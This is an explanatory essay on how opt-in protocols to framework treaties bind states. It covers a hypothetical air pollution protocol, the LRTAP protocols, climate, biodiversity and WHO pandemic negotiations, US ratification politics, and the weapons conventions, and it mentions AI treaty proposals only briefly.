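# Opt-in protocols to framework treaties, and their use for governing frontier AI

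## How a protocol to a framework treaty becomes binding, and on whom

A framework convention, or framework treaty, is an agreement between states that sets aims, general duties and institutions for a subject and leaves detailed obligations to later agreements, usually called protocols. A protocol is a treaty in its own right, so a state that has joined the framework is not bound by the protocol until it consents to that too. In the best-known example, the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer (1985) committed its parties in general terms to take protective measures, and the Montreal Protocol (1987) added specific obligations on ozone-depleting substances. The 1992 climate convention has the same structure, which some lawyers now propose for artificial intelligence.

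Matz-Lück (2009), in *Framework Conventions as Regulatory Tools*, found no legal definition or fixed model of a "framework convention", only some shared characteristics. The framework states the objectives, the broad commitments and a general system of governance, while parallel or later agreements set specific targets. Villalobos and Maas, in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, a study of whether such a treaty would suit AI, use a working definition: a generally multilateral treaty that sets up a two-step process, in which states first accept underspecified obligations and then specify them through protocols. The institutions are typically a conference of the parties, where member states meet and negotiate protocols, and an administrative secretariat. The general duties are vague, such as taking "measures" or developing policies, but they are binding once the framework is in force. Some frameworks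 also contain detailed rules. The Basel Convention on hazardous waste, for example, regulates transport in detail and left only the harder matter of liability to a protocol.

An opt-in protocol binds a state only if that state consents to it separately, whatever other treaties it has joined. Not all protocols are opt-in. The United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide* lists six kinds of instrument called protocols, including protocols of signature, which deal with side matters such as interpretation and which a state normally accepts automatically when it ratifies the main treaty. Opt-in protocols come in two main forms. An optional protocol is usually adopted on the same day as its parent treaty and adds obligations for parties that want them. The 1966 Optional Protocol to the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights is an example. A protocol based on a framework treaty turns the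 framework's general objectives into specific duties and may be adopted years later.

### One protocol, from adoption to a latecomer

Both forms follow the same legal steps as every other treaty. These steps come from the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), in force since 1980, which is separate from the Vienna convention on ozone. It defines a treaty as a written agreement between states under international law "whatever its particular designation", so its rules apply to protocols too. Many of these rules are defaults that apply only where the treaty in question does not address the point.

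In a hypothetical case, nine states, A to I, are parties to a framework convention on air pollution, and they negotiate a protocol that caps emissions of one pollutant. Under its closing articles, the protocol enters into force thirty days after the fifth state ratifies it. For any state that ratifies later, it enters into force thirty days after that state's own ratification.

| Date | Event | States with obligations under the protocol |
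|---|---|---|
| 10 March 2030 | The conference of the parties adopts the text; eight states vote for it and I votes against | None |
| 1 May 2030 | A, B, C, D, E, F and G sign | None |
| 12 November 2030 | A's parliament approves the protocol | None |
| 3 February 2031 | A deposits its instrument of ratification | None |
| 15 December 2031 | B, C and D deposit theirs | None |
| 1 June 2032 | H, which never signed, deposits an instrument of accession, the fifth deposit | None |
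| 1 July 2032 | The protocol enters into force | A, B, C, D, H |
| 20 January 2033 | F announces that it will not join | A, B, C, D, H |
| 1 September 2034 | E deposits its instrument of ratification | A, B, C, D, H |
| 1 October 2034 | The protocol enters into force for E | A, B, C, D, E, H |

Adoption settles a protocol's wording but does not bind any state to it. Even the eight states that voted in favour may still emit as much as before. Under Article 9 of the 1969 Convention, adoption requires the consent of all the states that drew up the text or, at an international conference, a two-thirds vote, unless the same majority chooses another rule. Framework conventions often name the body that adopts protocols. Under Article 28 of the Convention on Biological Diversity (CBD), for example, the conference of the parties adopts them, and the secretariat must circulate the proposed text at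 least six months before the meeting.

The final clauses, which are the closing articles on signature, ratification, entry into force and similar matters, do apply from the day of adoption. A clause on how to ratify would be useless if it took effect only after enough states had ratified. The United Nations' *Final Clauses of Multilateral Treaties* (2003), a drafting manual, treats the final clauses as immediately applicable for that reason.

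Signature comes next, and people often mistake it for the moment of commitment. A treaty can provide that signature alone binds a state (Article 12 of the 1969 Convention), but multilateral treaties rarely do so, according to the United Nations' *Treaty Handbook* (2012). States usually sign subject to ratification, which signals an intention to join and creates one interim duty under Article 18, to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. This duty is much weaker than a duty to obey the treaty. State E, having signed, can keep emitting above the cap in 2031 without obvious breach, since the cap does not yet apply to it. The interim duty also ends once a signatory makes clear that it will not become a party, as F does in January 2033. G signs and then does nothing, so its duty continues, because silence is not a clear statement of intention.

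A parliament's approval of a protocol is separate from ratification in the international sense. A's parliament approves the protocol on 12 November 2030, and newspapers in A might well report that the country has "ratified" it, but A's legal position toward other states has not changed. According to the United Nations handbook, domestic approval cannot establish a state's consent toward other states. To establish that consent, the head of state, head of government or foreign minister must sign an instrument of ratification, and the state must deliver it to the depositary, the treaty's official custodian. The UN Secretary-General is the depositary for more than 550 multilateral treaties. Separating signature from ratification gives a government time to win approval at home and pass any laws the treaty requires. There is generally no deadline for ratification, so this period can last indefinitely.

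Acceptance and approval have the same legal effect as ratification, and some states use them when their constitutions do not require the head of state to ratify. Accession replaces signature and ratification with a single step, and it is how H joins. According to the handbook, many environmental treaties allow accession from the day after the signature period closes, while disarmament treaties may allow it only once the treaty is in force. If the invented protocol had followed the disarmament pattern, H could not have made the fifth deposit.

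A consents on 3 February 2031 but has no obligation to cut emissions for almost seventeen months. Article 2 of the 1969 Convention calls a state that has consented to be bound a "contracting State", whether or not the treaty is in force, and a "party" once the treaty is in force for it. While it waits, A must still not defeat the protocol's purpose, provided that entry into force "is not unduly delayed". If the protocol stalls at four ratifications, the states that joined early are therefore not bound by that duty indefinitely.

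A protocol's drafters decide how many ratifications it needs. Under Article 24, a treaty enters into force in whatever way it provides or the negotiating states agree. If there is no such provision or agreement, it enters into force only when all of those states have consented to be bound. In the invented case, F's refusal alone would then have kept the protocol from ever taking effect. Drafters also have to say how to count a body such as the European Union when it joins alongside its own members. A common solution is not to count the organisation's instrument in addition to those of its member states, as in the Stockholm Convention on persistent organic pollutants, which the United Nations manual quotes.

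The cap first becomes binding on 1 July 2032. From then on, the five parties must perform the protocol in good faith, and none can use its domestic law to justify failing to do so (Articles 26 and 27). Unless the protocol shows a different intention, it does not apply to acts that ended before it entered into force for the state concerned (Article 28). E joins in 2034, so it can lawfully emit above the cap for two years longer than A. By default, a state that joins late is bound from the day it consents, but this protocol adds thirty days.

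States that want a treaty to take effect sooner can apply it provisionally. Article 25 allows them to apply all or part of a treaty before it enters into force if the treaty says so or the negotiating states agree. The 1994 agreement on Part XI of the Law of the Sea Convention, which concerns deep seabed mining, provided that if it was not in force by 16 November 1994, states would apply it provisionally until it was. According to the handbook, some treaties also let a single state do this after entry into force, while its own approval procedure is still running. With such a clause in the protocol, E could have observed the cap from 2032 while its legislature deliberated. The weakness of provisional application is that a state can normally end it just by giving notice that it does not intend to become a party, whereas a full party has to follow the rules on withdrawal.

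A framework can save time in drafting a protocol, because the conference, the secretariat and the agreed objectives already exist when negotiations begin, but it does not speed up parliamentary approval. The United Nations guide describes protocols as allowing "a more simplified and accelerated treaty-making process". Matz-Lück disagrees, arguing that protocols are subject to the law of treaties like any other treaty, and so are not in themselves easier to negotiate or more flexible. She is right about the legal steps, since the invented protocol had to go through all of them.

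### States outside the protocol

F, G and I remain parties to the framework and non-parties to the protocol. Under Article 34 of the 1969 Convention, a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights for a third state "without its consent". No vote by the five founding parties can therefore extend the cap to I, however large I's emissions are. An obligation can arise for an outsider only if the parties intend it and the outsider expressly accepts it in writing. Rights are easier to grant, because an outsider is presumed to assent to a benefit until it indicates otherwise.

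A treaty rule can bind states that haven't consented to it only by becoming customary international law, a possibility that Article 38 leaves open. This process is slow and uncertain. It depends on states coming to recognise the rule as custom, and nobody drafting a protocol can arrange that in advance.

When one state has joined both the framework convention and the protocol, and another has joined only the convention, Article 30 provides that the convention governs their relations because it is the treaty they share. State A and state I still owe each other whatever the convention requires, such as cooperation or reports on emissions, but state A cannot complain under the protocol if state I exceeds the cap.

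### Other ways to add or remove obligations

Several other devices also leave different states with different duties, and it is easy to confuse them with an opt-in protocol.

An amendment changes the text of an existing treaty, while a protocol is a separate treaty that leaves the framework's text unchanged. An amendment can still divide members much as a protocol does, because under the default rule in Article 40 it does not bind an existing party that declines to join it. Bélanger and Morin (2023), in *Treaty amendment procedures*, surveyed 491 amendment procedures across 691 environmental agreements and concluded that amended treaties risk splitting into different bundles of obligations for different members. Their example is the Stockholm Convention, whose parties added 20 substances to an original list of 12. By their count, Australia had accepted none of the additions, India eight and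 China 11. The difference between amendments and protocols is clearer for new members. A state that joins after an amendment is in force becomes a party to the amended treaty unless it says otherwise, whereas a state that joins a framework after a protocol is in force becomes a party to the framework alone.

Some treaties put technical rules into an annex and provide that a change to the annex binds every party except those that object within a set time. A government that is too busy or indifferent to act is therefore bound by the change, whereas it would not be bound by an opt-in protocol. G signed the protocol and then did nothing, so it has no cap on its emissions. If the same cap had come in an annex of this kind, G would have been bound because it did not object.

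A reservation is a statement that a state makes when signing or joining a treaty, by which it tries to exclude or modify some of that treaty's provisions as they apply to itself. Under Articles 19 to 21 of the 1969 Convention, a treaty may forbid reservations, and where it does not, a reservation must still be compatible with the treaty's object and purpose. Reservations are also reciprocal, so if D joined the protocol but reserved against its reporting rules, the other parties that accepted the reservation could ignore those rules toward D to the same extent. A state that stays out of a protocol never takes on its obligations, so it needs no exception from them and faces no objections to one.

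Any group of states can also write a free-standing treaty at any time, following the same steps of signature, ratification and entry into force. Villalobos and Maas call this the piecemeal approach, in which each treaty regulates one isolated part of a larger problem and sets up no mechanism for the next agreement. Members of such a treaty have no obligations under a parent convention, but they also start without the institutions one would provide.

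### Who may join

Most protocols to framework conventions are closed, meaning that only parties to the framework can join them. Under Article 16 of the ozone convention, as published by UNEP (the United Nations Environment Programme), a state can join a protocol such as the Montreal Protocol only if it is already a party to the convention or becomes one at the same time. Protocols to the climate convention are likewise open only to its parties. InforMEA, a United Nations information portal on environmental treaties, includes the restriction in its definition of a protocol, as an additional agreement that "the parties to the convention concerned" must sign and ratify.

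This restriction on who may join a protocol usually comes with one on who decides. Article 16 of the ozone convention leaves decisions about a protocol to the parties to that protocol, so a state that has joined only the convention has no vote on the Montreal Protocol's rules. Where the same meeting serves both treaties, the rule has to separate the states that may decide from the others attending. The Institut de Droit International (2023), a scholarly society of international lawyers, describes how this works under the Paris Agreement. The climate convention's conference of the parties is also the agreement's governing body, and when it meets in that role, convention parties that have not joined the agreement may take part only as observers. The ozone regime instead has a separate meeting of the Montreal Protocol's parties, held in conjunction with the convention's.

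A few agreements are open to states outside the parent convention. Villalobos and Maas note that some framework conventions have implementation agreements of this kind. In human rights law, the Convention on the Rights of the Child (1989) has two such protocols, both from 2000, one on children in armed conflict and the other on the sale of children, child prostitution and child pornography. The United States joined both without joining the convention. Joining created obligations, at least on paper. According to the United Nations handbook, a state joining the protocol on armed conflict must deposit a binding declaration that sets out the minimum age at which it will accept volunteers into its armed forces and its safeguards against forced recruitment.

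Unlike a closed protocol, an open one can thus bring in a powerful state that objects to the parent treaty as a whole. But states that want only the protocol then no longer have a reason to accept the framework's general duties. And if the protocol relies on the framework's institutions, a state outside the framework may have to answer to a body in which it has no seat, unless the drafters give it one.

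Drafters can also limit a state's freedom to join the framework without any protocols. The 1980 convention on conventional weapons that cause excessive injury or strike indiscriminately puts its specific rules in protocols. A state that joins the convention must at the same time accept at least two of them, but it can choose which.

Separate consent lets willing states go further than the whole membership would, and lets unwilling states stay out without legal penalty. In the invented case, six of the nine states accept a cap on their emissions that State I could have blocked if the protocol had required every state's consent. State I stays in the framework and emits as it likes. If it is a minor polluter, the six lose very little by going ahead without it. If it produces most of the pollutant, the air can stay nearly as dirty as it was in 2030 even when the protocol is fully in force and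 all its parties comply.

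## Deciding what the framework fixes and what waits for a protocol

If the drafters in the invented air pollution case had put the emissions cap in the framework itself, it would have bound every state that joined, but state I would probably not have joined. The more drafters put in the first treaty, the fewer states are likely to accept it, or the longer they will take to agree on it.

One reason to wait is that states may not yet know enough to write a good rule. Multilateral treaties are hard to amend, and Villalobos and Maas warn that a detailed rule agreed under pressure and through hurried compromise can stay in place for decades. Governments that disagree about numbers may also still agree about aims, which is enough for a first treaty. That treaty gives them a conference where they keep meeting. Villalobos and Maas cite the legal scholar Timothy Meyer, who regards membership of such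 a body as a commitment in itself, because each state gives up some freedom to choose its negotiating partners issue by issue and gains a guaranteed seat in later talks.

General duties can be almost impossible to breach. Under Article 4 of the WHO Pandemic Agreement, which the World Health Organization's member states adopted in May 2025, each party "shall" develop or strengthen plans for preventing and detecting outbreaks, but in accordance with its national law, subject to the availability of resources and taking into account its national circumstances (WHO, 2025). A government that did very little could defend itself on any of those grounds. Villalobos and Maas note that general duties usually set a minimum and no maximum, so ambitious governments can go further while others do only the minimum. They also point to research that attributes the slow pace of emission cuts partly to the climate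 convention's lack of concrete obligations. Meanwhile, a treaty's conference and secretariat can operate for years with nothing to enforce.

### Eight protocols on air pollution

The Convention on Long-Range Transboundary Air Pollution (1979) has used this approach more often than most, with eight protocols in twenty years. Lakes in Sweden and Norway were losing their fish to acid rain, caused largely by sulphur from power stations in other countries. The Nordic governments wanted binding cuts, but Britain and West Germany resisted. The resulting convention, negotiated under the UN Economic Commission for Europe (which also includes the United States and Canada), obliges its parties to "endeavour to limit" air pollution and reduce it gradually "as far as possible", but sets no figure or date.

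| Protocol | What it added | Adopted | In force | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva, monitoring | Shared funding for EMEP, the programme that measures and models pollution crossing borders | Sept 1984 | Jan 1988 | 3.3 |
| Helsinki, sulphur | A 30% cut for every party | July 1985 | Sept 1987 | 2.2 |
| Sofia, nitrogen oxides | A freeze, generally at 1987 levels | Oct 1988 | Feb 1991 | 2.3 |
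| Geneva, volatile organic compounds | A 30% cut, with alternatives for some parties | Nov 1991 | Sept 1997 | 5.9 |
| Oslo, sulphur | A different ceiling for each party | June 1994 | Aug 1998 | 4.1 |
| Aarhus, heavy metals | Controls on cadmium, lead and mercury | June 1998 | Dec 2003 | 5.5 |
| Aarhus, persistent organic pollutants | Bans and restrictions on listed chemicals | June 1998 | Oct 2003 | 5.3 |
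| Gothenburg, several pollutants | National ceilings for four pollutants at once | Nov 1999 | May 2005 | 5.5 |

The first protocol funded measurement and did not require anyone to emit less. Measurement was cheap, and even the reluctant governments could accept it. The first binding duty to cut emissions took effect in September 1987, almost eight years after states had signed the convention. The later protocols took longer to enter into force than the early ones, possibly because they required more of states, although the end of the Cold War also changed which states existed and what their parliaments had time to consider.

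It is hard to say how much all this achieved. *The 1979 Convention on Long-Range Transboundary Air Pollution* (Byrne, 2015), a review of the regime after 35 years, starts from the premise that no definitive method exists for judging whether an environmental regime is effective. Researchers have, however, done a serious statistical test of the Helsinki protocol's effect.

### The Helsinki protocol and the states that would have cut anyway

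Under the Helsinki protocol, each party had to cut its annual sulphur emissions, or the amount crossing its borders, by at least 30% from 1980 levels by 1993. The figure was a political choice, not based on any calculation of what lakes and forests could tolerate. Ten governments had already promised a 30% cut at a meeting in Ottawa in March 1984, more than a year before the protocol existed, and others joined this "30% club" in the following months. West Germany, one of the ten, had dropped its opposition after alarm about its own dying forests.

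Article 9 of the protocol (UNECE 1985) opened it for signature in Helsinki for five days, only to states and organisations already party to the convention. Twenty-one countries signed. Britain, the United States and Poland, all among the region's largest emitters, did not. Britain and the United States objected partly to the base year, because their emissions had been falling before 1980 and the protocol gave them no credit for that. Poland depended heavily on coal. The protocol needed sixteen ratifications, from any states, so five signatories could have dropped out without stopping it, and the three large emitters that had not signed could not block it. It entered into force ninety days after the sixteenth ratification.

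By 1993 every party had met the target, and together they had cut their sulphur emissions by more than half. Several early analyses credited the protocol with at least some of this. Ringquist and Kostadinova (2005), in *Assessing the Effectiveness of International Environmental Agreements*, objected that those analyses had treated ratification as random. States choose whether to join, and the ones that do may be those that expect to meet the target anyway.

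Suppose, for example, that ratifiers cut their emissions by 50% and other states by 30%. If we simply compared the two groups, we would attribute the 20-point difference to the protocol. But if the ratifiers' existing plans would have produced a 48% cut, the protocol was responsible for only 2 points. The other 18 points reflect which states chose to join. Some ratifiers did have such plans. France was replacing fossil-fuel power stations with nuclear ones, and West Germany had adopted strict limits for its large power stations in 1983.

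Ringquist and Kostadinova therefore accounted for the decision to ratify when estimating the protocol's effect on emissions. They found that ratifying states reduced their emissions substantially, but that the protocol itself had no discernible effect. Britain's record fits this finding, since it cut its sulphur emissions by roughly a third between 1980 and 1993 without joining the protocol.

This result comes from comparing only a few dozen countries, so a modest effect would be easy to miss. The protocol may also have had an effect before anyone ratified it, if governments made their promises in 1984 because they expected a treaty. Or it may have put pressure on non-members like Britain, which would shrink the measured difference between them and members. Later work, using a newer emissions dataset and estimates of how each country's emissions would have developed without the protocols,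 did find sizeable reductions from Helsinki and from the two pollution protocols that followed it. The protocol's effect is therefore still in dispute. But it seems safe to conclude that perfect compliance is poor evidence of success, because a target that every member meets with room to spare may not have required much of any of them.

### What waiting bought at Oslo

The second sulphur protocol, signed in Oslo in 1994, dropped the uniform percentage. By then EMEP could estimate how much of each country's sulphur fell on each of its neighbours. Researchers had also mapped critical loads, the amount of deposition an ecosystem can absorb without lasting harm. The negotiators used a computer model to look for the cheapest set of national cuts that would close 60% of the gap between 1990 deposition and the critical loads, then bargained from the results.

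The targets varied widely by country. Germany had to cut its emissions by 83% from 1980 levels by 2000 and Spain by 35%, while Greece and Portugal did not have to cut theirs at all by then. Britain, which had refused a flat 30% cut nine years earlier, accepted cuts of 50% by 2000 and 80% by 2010 and ratified the protocol.

A flat rate is easy to negotiate because nobody has to justify being treated differently. It is also wasteful, because it requires the same effort where cuts are expensive as where they are cheap, and ignores where the pollution lands. Negotiators could not have written the Oslo targets in 1979, because the data did not exist. This is probably the best evidence in the air pollution record for leaving a duty until later. But the data came from EMEP, a monitoring programme that had started work before the convention was signed, and fifteen years of waiting without such a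 programme would have produced very little of it. By the time the targets were agreed, the science had improved, but Britain had also begun to switch from coal to gas for its own reasons, which made it much cheaper to promise an 80% cut.

### How long the second step takes

Villalobos and Maas measure delay as the time between the framework's entry into force and that of the later agreement. On this basis, the Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement came eleven and twenty-two years after the climate convention, the two biodiversity protocols came ten and twenty-one years after theirs, and the Montreal Protocol came only four months after the ozone convention. The measure makes the ozone regime look faster than it was, because the ozone convention took three and a half years to enter into force. It also combines the time negotiators needed with the time governments needed to ratify. The table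 below separates the two, in years.

| Framework | Later agreement | Framework adopted to later agreement adopted | Later agreement adopted to in force | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone, 1985 | Montreal Protocol, 1987 | 2.5 | 1.3 | 3.8 |
| Climate, 1992 | Kyoto Protocol, 1997 | 5.6 | 7.2 | 12.8 |
| Climate, 1992 | Paris Agreement, 2015 | 23.6 | 0.9 | 24.5 |
| Biodiversity, 1992 | Cartagena Protocol on biosafety, 2000 | 7.7 | 3.6 | 11.3 |
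| Biodiversity, 1992 | Nagoya Protocol on genetic resources, 2010 | 18.4 | 4.0 | 22.4 |

More than half of Kyoto's delay came after negotiations had finished, largely because its conditions for entry into force were hard to meet. For the other four agreements, reaching an agreed text took most of the time.

Matz-Lück, as Villalobos and Maas paraphrase her, explains delays like these by arguing that needing a framework at all is a sign of political stalemate, so negotiating any protocol with specific, enforceable duties will also be long and difficult. Her claim about stalemate holds up well. In 1979 the Nordic states could not get binding sulphur cuts. In 1985 the United States, Canada and the Nordic states wanted to restrict particular uses of ozone-depleting chemicals, the European Community preferred a limit on production capacity, and the ozone convention contained neither. In 1992 the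 United States refused binding emission targets in the climate convention.

The second half is much weaker, because those stalemates did not last equally long. The ozone negotiators ended theirs in two and a half years. British scientists reported the Antarctic ozone hole two months after the convention was signed, which made the problem harder to dismiss even though its cause was still unproven in 1987. The Montreal Protocol's trade rules and other incentives also gave hesitant states reasons to join. West Germany's change of mind did much to end the stalemate on sulphur. The climate dispute over who should accept binding targets was still unresolved in 2015. A framework therefore does seem to record a disagreement, but it does not reliably show how long the disagreement will last.

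The biodiversity figures also overstate the deadlock. The convention covers several subjects, and its parties spent part of the eighteen years before the Nagoya Protocol on biosafety, which they took up before genetic resources. More fundamentally, the claim is difficult to test because states tend to use frameworks for the problems they find hard. Nobody can know how long a detailed climate treaty would have taken if the negotiators in 1992 had refused to sign anything vaguer.

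### Ways to shorten the wait

One remedy is a hybrid treaty, which sets firm rules on the points that states already agree on and leaves only the contested ones for protocols. The Basel Convention does this, with transport rules in the treaty and liability left to a protocol. Villalobos and Maas recommend a hybrid for AI, and suggest that if states will not accept a full system for checking compliance, the treaty should include at least a basic one that the conference can expand by its own decisions, without another round of ratification. A weakness of the hybrid is that the duties everyone can accept at the start are likely to be ones that most members already meet, as with the 30% sulphur cut. Measurement may be the exception, since it is easy to agree on and the Oslo targets depended on it.

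Drafters can also list the protocols that the parties must negotiate, and set deadlines for them. Villalobos and Maas propose such a list, open to additions, because most frameworks leave the subjects of their protocols vague. In practice, governments have usually set deadlines by conference resolution rather than in the treaty, and have mostly met them. The 1985 ozone conference aimed for a protocol by 1987, and governments adopted one that year. The climate parties decided in 1995 to finish a protocol by 1997, and adopted the Kyoto Protocol on time. They missed their 2009 deadline for agreeing on its successor at Copenhagen, but in 2011 they set a 2015 deadline for a new agreement and met it.

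But a deadline for negotiating a protocol doesn't make parliaments ratify it. Article 12 of the Basel Convention required the parties to cooperate on a liability protocol "as soon as practicable". They adopted it in December 1999, after six years of negotiation and more than ten years after the convention. Over two decades later, it still had too few ratifications to enter into force.

The Pandemic Agreement goes further and keeps the whole treaty closed to signature until its missing part is ready. Member states adopted the agreement in May 2025 without settling the annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing. The annex would have countries rapidly share samples and genetic sequences of pathogens that could cause a pandemic, and in return get access to the resulting vaccines, tests and treatments. Under the resolution that WHO published alongside the agreement, states cannot sign until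 the Health Assembly, where all WHO members meet, has adopted the annex. The agreement then needs 60 ratifications to take effect, according to IISD, a sustainable development institute. States will ratify the agreement and annex together, so the annex will bind every party, unlike an opt-in protocol.

Keeping the treaty closed until both halves are ready appeals to developing countries because, in an ordinary framework, they might have accepted duties on surveillance first and bargained over vaccines afterwards, when they had less left to withhold. But it also allows a dispute over the annex to hold up everything else.

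That is what has happened so far. The resolution called for a finished annex by May 2026, but negotiators ran out of time. The WHO statement in Africa Global Village's *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations* (2026) set a new target of May 2027, or earlier if the Assembly held a special session. Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing* reported that a central dispute after the July round was over developed countries' demand that users have anonymous access to genetic sequences. If nobody knows which company used a sequence, it is hard to make that company share the vaccine it developed. In September, delegates were still discussing what counts as a "pathogen with pandemic potential", according to *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026), written for the advocacy group Third World Network.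 Some delegations told the group that they saw no reason to rush.

A ninth round of negotiations ended on 13 November 2026 with "significant progress" but no annex, and the negotiators scheduled three more rounds for January to March (Boursorama, *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies*, 2026). The member states repeated their commitment to finalize the annex by May 2027 (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026). Even if they succeed, countries must then ratify the agreement, and Greenup and Morich warned in *The Pandemic Agreement Is Adopted* (2025) that reaching 60 ratifications could take years.

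The delay also holds up other work that the agreement leaves for later. Under the articles on supply, finance and institutions in WHO (2025), the first conference of the parties must define how a global supply network for medical products will operate. The parties have twelve months from entry into force to agree terms for the financing mechanism, and they will consider a mechanism to support implementation at their second meeting. None of these timetables can start until the annex is finished. If a pandemic comes before then, the resolution only urges governments to act voluntarily.

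### Getting the second step approved at home

Anything drafters leave for a protocol also needs a second round of national approval, which can decide whether the United States joins at all. The Constitution requires two-thirds of the senators present to consent to a treaty. Presidents also enter many international agreements without asking the Senate, relying on existing law, an earlier treaty or their own powers. Americans call these executive agreements, but they bind the country under international law just as treaties do. The United States joined the 1979 air pollution convention and later its nitrogen protocol this way.

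President George H. W. Bush submitted the climate convention to the Senate, which consented in October 1992, four months after he had signed it. It helped that the convention aimed to return emissions to 1990 levels but set no binding target. But the Foreign Relations Committee's report recorded an understanding that any later agreement on targets and timetables would have to come back to the Senate.

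The committee had agreements like the Kyoto Protocol in mind. In July 1997, five months before negotiators adopted it, the Senate voted 95 to 0 for a resolution opposing any protocol that set new limits for developed countries unless developing countries also took on commitments in the same period. The Clinton administration signed the Kyoto Protocol in 1998 but never submitted it to the Senate for consent.

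The negotiators of the Paris Agreement wrote it with this history in mind. Each party must submit a national emissions target and report on its progress, but has no legal duty to achieve the target. On the last day of the talks, the American delegation insisted on changing one "shall" to "should" in a sentence about developed countries' targets. President Obama accepted the agreement in September 2016, less than nine months after its adoption, without seeking the Senate's consent. His administration regarded the binding duties as procedural and already covered by the 1992 convention and existing American law.

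Critics replied that the 1992 understanding covered targets, and that Paris contained many. The administration answered that the understanding covered only binding targets. That position was arguable, and the understanding had more political weight than legal force, because it appeared in a committee report and was not a formal condition of the Senate's consent. But a later president can reverse one president's acceptance, and Donald Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement in both of his terms. Drafters who want quick American acceptance have to limit a protocol's binding duties to what a president can already carry out under existing law. In the Paris Agreement, this meant that the emission cuts themselves were not binding.

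## Choosing where a protocol is negotiated and by what vote

In the invented air pollution case, state I voted against the protocol in March 2030, lost, and stayed out. If the conference had required consensus, state I's objection would have blocked the protocol, and the eight states that wanted a cap would have had nothing to ratify. Opting in already protects a state from duties it has not accepted, while a consensus rule also lets that state stop the others from agreeing on duties among themselves.

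Treaties affect states that have not joined them. Allies that have banned a weapon may refuse to store it or to help in operations that use it. Export customers disappear, and a rule that most states follow can eventually become customary law. A government with a lot invested in a weapon therefore has reasons to care about the text even if it never intends to join, and to prefer a forum where it can block a treaty.

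### Joining and blocking under the 1980 convention

The 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) has very permissive rules for joining but very strict rules for adopting anything new. A joining state chooses which protocols to accept, with a minimum of two, and under Article 4 it can accept others at any time. The United States, one of 128 parties, joined in 1995 with the protocols on undetectable fragments and on mines, and did not accept the one on incendiary weapons until 2009. Under Article 5, a protocol enters into force six months after the twentieth state consents to it, even if none of the twenty has ever owned the weapon.

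Article 7 deals with wars in which only some of the participants have accepted a protocol. Some older treaties on the law of war stopped applying to a whole conflict if one of the states fighting in it was not a party. Suppose that A is at war with B and C, and that A and B have accepted the protocol on incendiary weapons but C has not. Under Article 7, A and B must still follow the protocol toward each other. A does not have to follow it toward C unless C accepts and applies it and notifies the depositary. Even without the protocol, the general law of war protects C's soldiers and civilians.

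| Protocol | Adopted | In force | Parties (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| I, fragments that X-rays cannot detect | Oct 1980 | Dec 1983 | 120 |
| II, mines and booby traps | Oct 1980 | Dec 1983 | 95 |
| III, incendiary weapons | Oct 1980 | Dec 1983 | 115 |
| IV, blinding lasers | Oct 1995 | July 1998 | 110 |
| II as amended, mines and booby traps | May 1996 | Dec 1998 | 105 |
| V, explosives left behind after a war | Nov 2003 | Nov 2006 | Just under 100 |

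Getting a new protocol adopted is much harder, because the parties decide by consensus. Article 8 lets a majority of the parties call a conference on a new protocol, with all states invited. But the conference must adopt the protocol "in the same manner as this Convention", and the states that wrote the convention in 1980 adopted it without a vote, so an opponent could argue that a new protocol needs consensus too.

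### Lasers, mines and cluster munitions

In October 1995, the parties agreed by consensus to ban blinding laser weapons, which hardly any army had. Sweden and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) had campaigned for the ban for years. The United States had been developing laser weapons and resisted at first, but its defence department renounced blinding lasers a few weeks before the parties adopted the ban. The ban covers only lasers specifically designed to cause permanent blindness, and exempts blindness as a side effect of other military lasers, such as those used against optical equipment. The United States, Russia and China all eventually joined, giving up very little that they wanted.

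The same 1995 conference failed to agree on antipersonnel mines, because armies had tens of millions of them and used them, and it had to resume the following year. The amended protocol of May 1996 required mines to be detectable, and those scattered from a distance to destroy or deactivate themselves. It let armies keep using other antipersonnel mines in marked and guarded areas, and allowed states to delay some of the technical requirements for nine years.

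Governments that wanted a ban then left the forum. At a meeting in Ottawa in October 1996, the Canadian foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited them to return in December 1997 to sign a treaty, which they had yet to negotiate. Austria supplied a draft, and the final negotiations took place in Oslo in September 1997, under rules that allowed a two-thirds vote if consensus failed. The United States attended and asked for an exception for Korea, a nine-year delay and an exemption for antipersonnel mines packaged with anti-tank mines. It could not hold up the text until it got them, as it could have in the CCW, and it withdrew its proposals. The others adopted a complete ban, and 122 states signed it in December.

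At its height, the Ottawa treaty had more than 160 parties, though several European members have recently withdrawn. Its members have destroyed more than 50 million stockpiled mines. The United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and both Koreas never joined, but the treaty may still have influenced some of them. WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026) notes that the United States stopped deploying antipersonnel mines and reduced its stocks over time. Even so, the United States agreed in 2024 to supply such mines to Ukraine.

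All of those outsiders except North Korea are parties to the amended CCW protocol of 1996. The Ottawa treaty binds other states to stricter rules, but the protocol still has value because it applies to most of the major armies. However, it constrains its members only weakly. Russia is a party, and has laid antipersonnel mines on a very large scale in Ukraine since 2022.

Cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area and leave many unexploded, followed a similar course at first. In November 2006 the CCW parties refused to start negotiations on a treaty. Norway launched its own process, which produced a ban in Dublin in May 2008, again under rules that would have allowed a vote. Britain had resisted a complete ban, but during the final week its prime minister ordered all British cluster munitions withdrawn. The United States did not attend, but its allies obtained an article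 allowing members to take part in military operations with states that still use the weapon. About 110 states are now parties, but the United States, Russia, China and Brazil are not.

The outside process also changed positions inside the CCW. The United States opposed negotiations in 2006 but supported them in 2007. By 2011 the CCW had a draft protocol that would have banned cluster munitions made before 1980 and restricted newer ones, with up to twelve years to comply. American officials argued that it would cover the states holding most of the world's stocks, none of which had joined the 2008 treaty.

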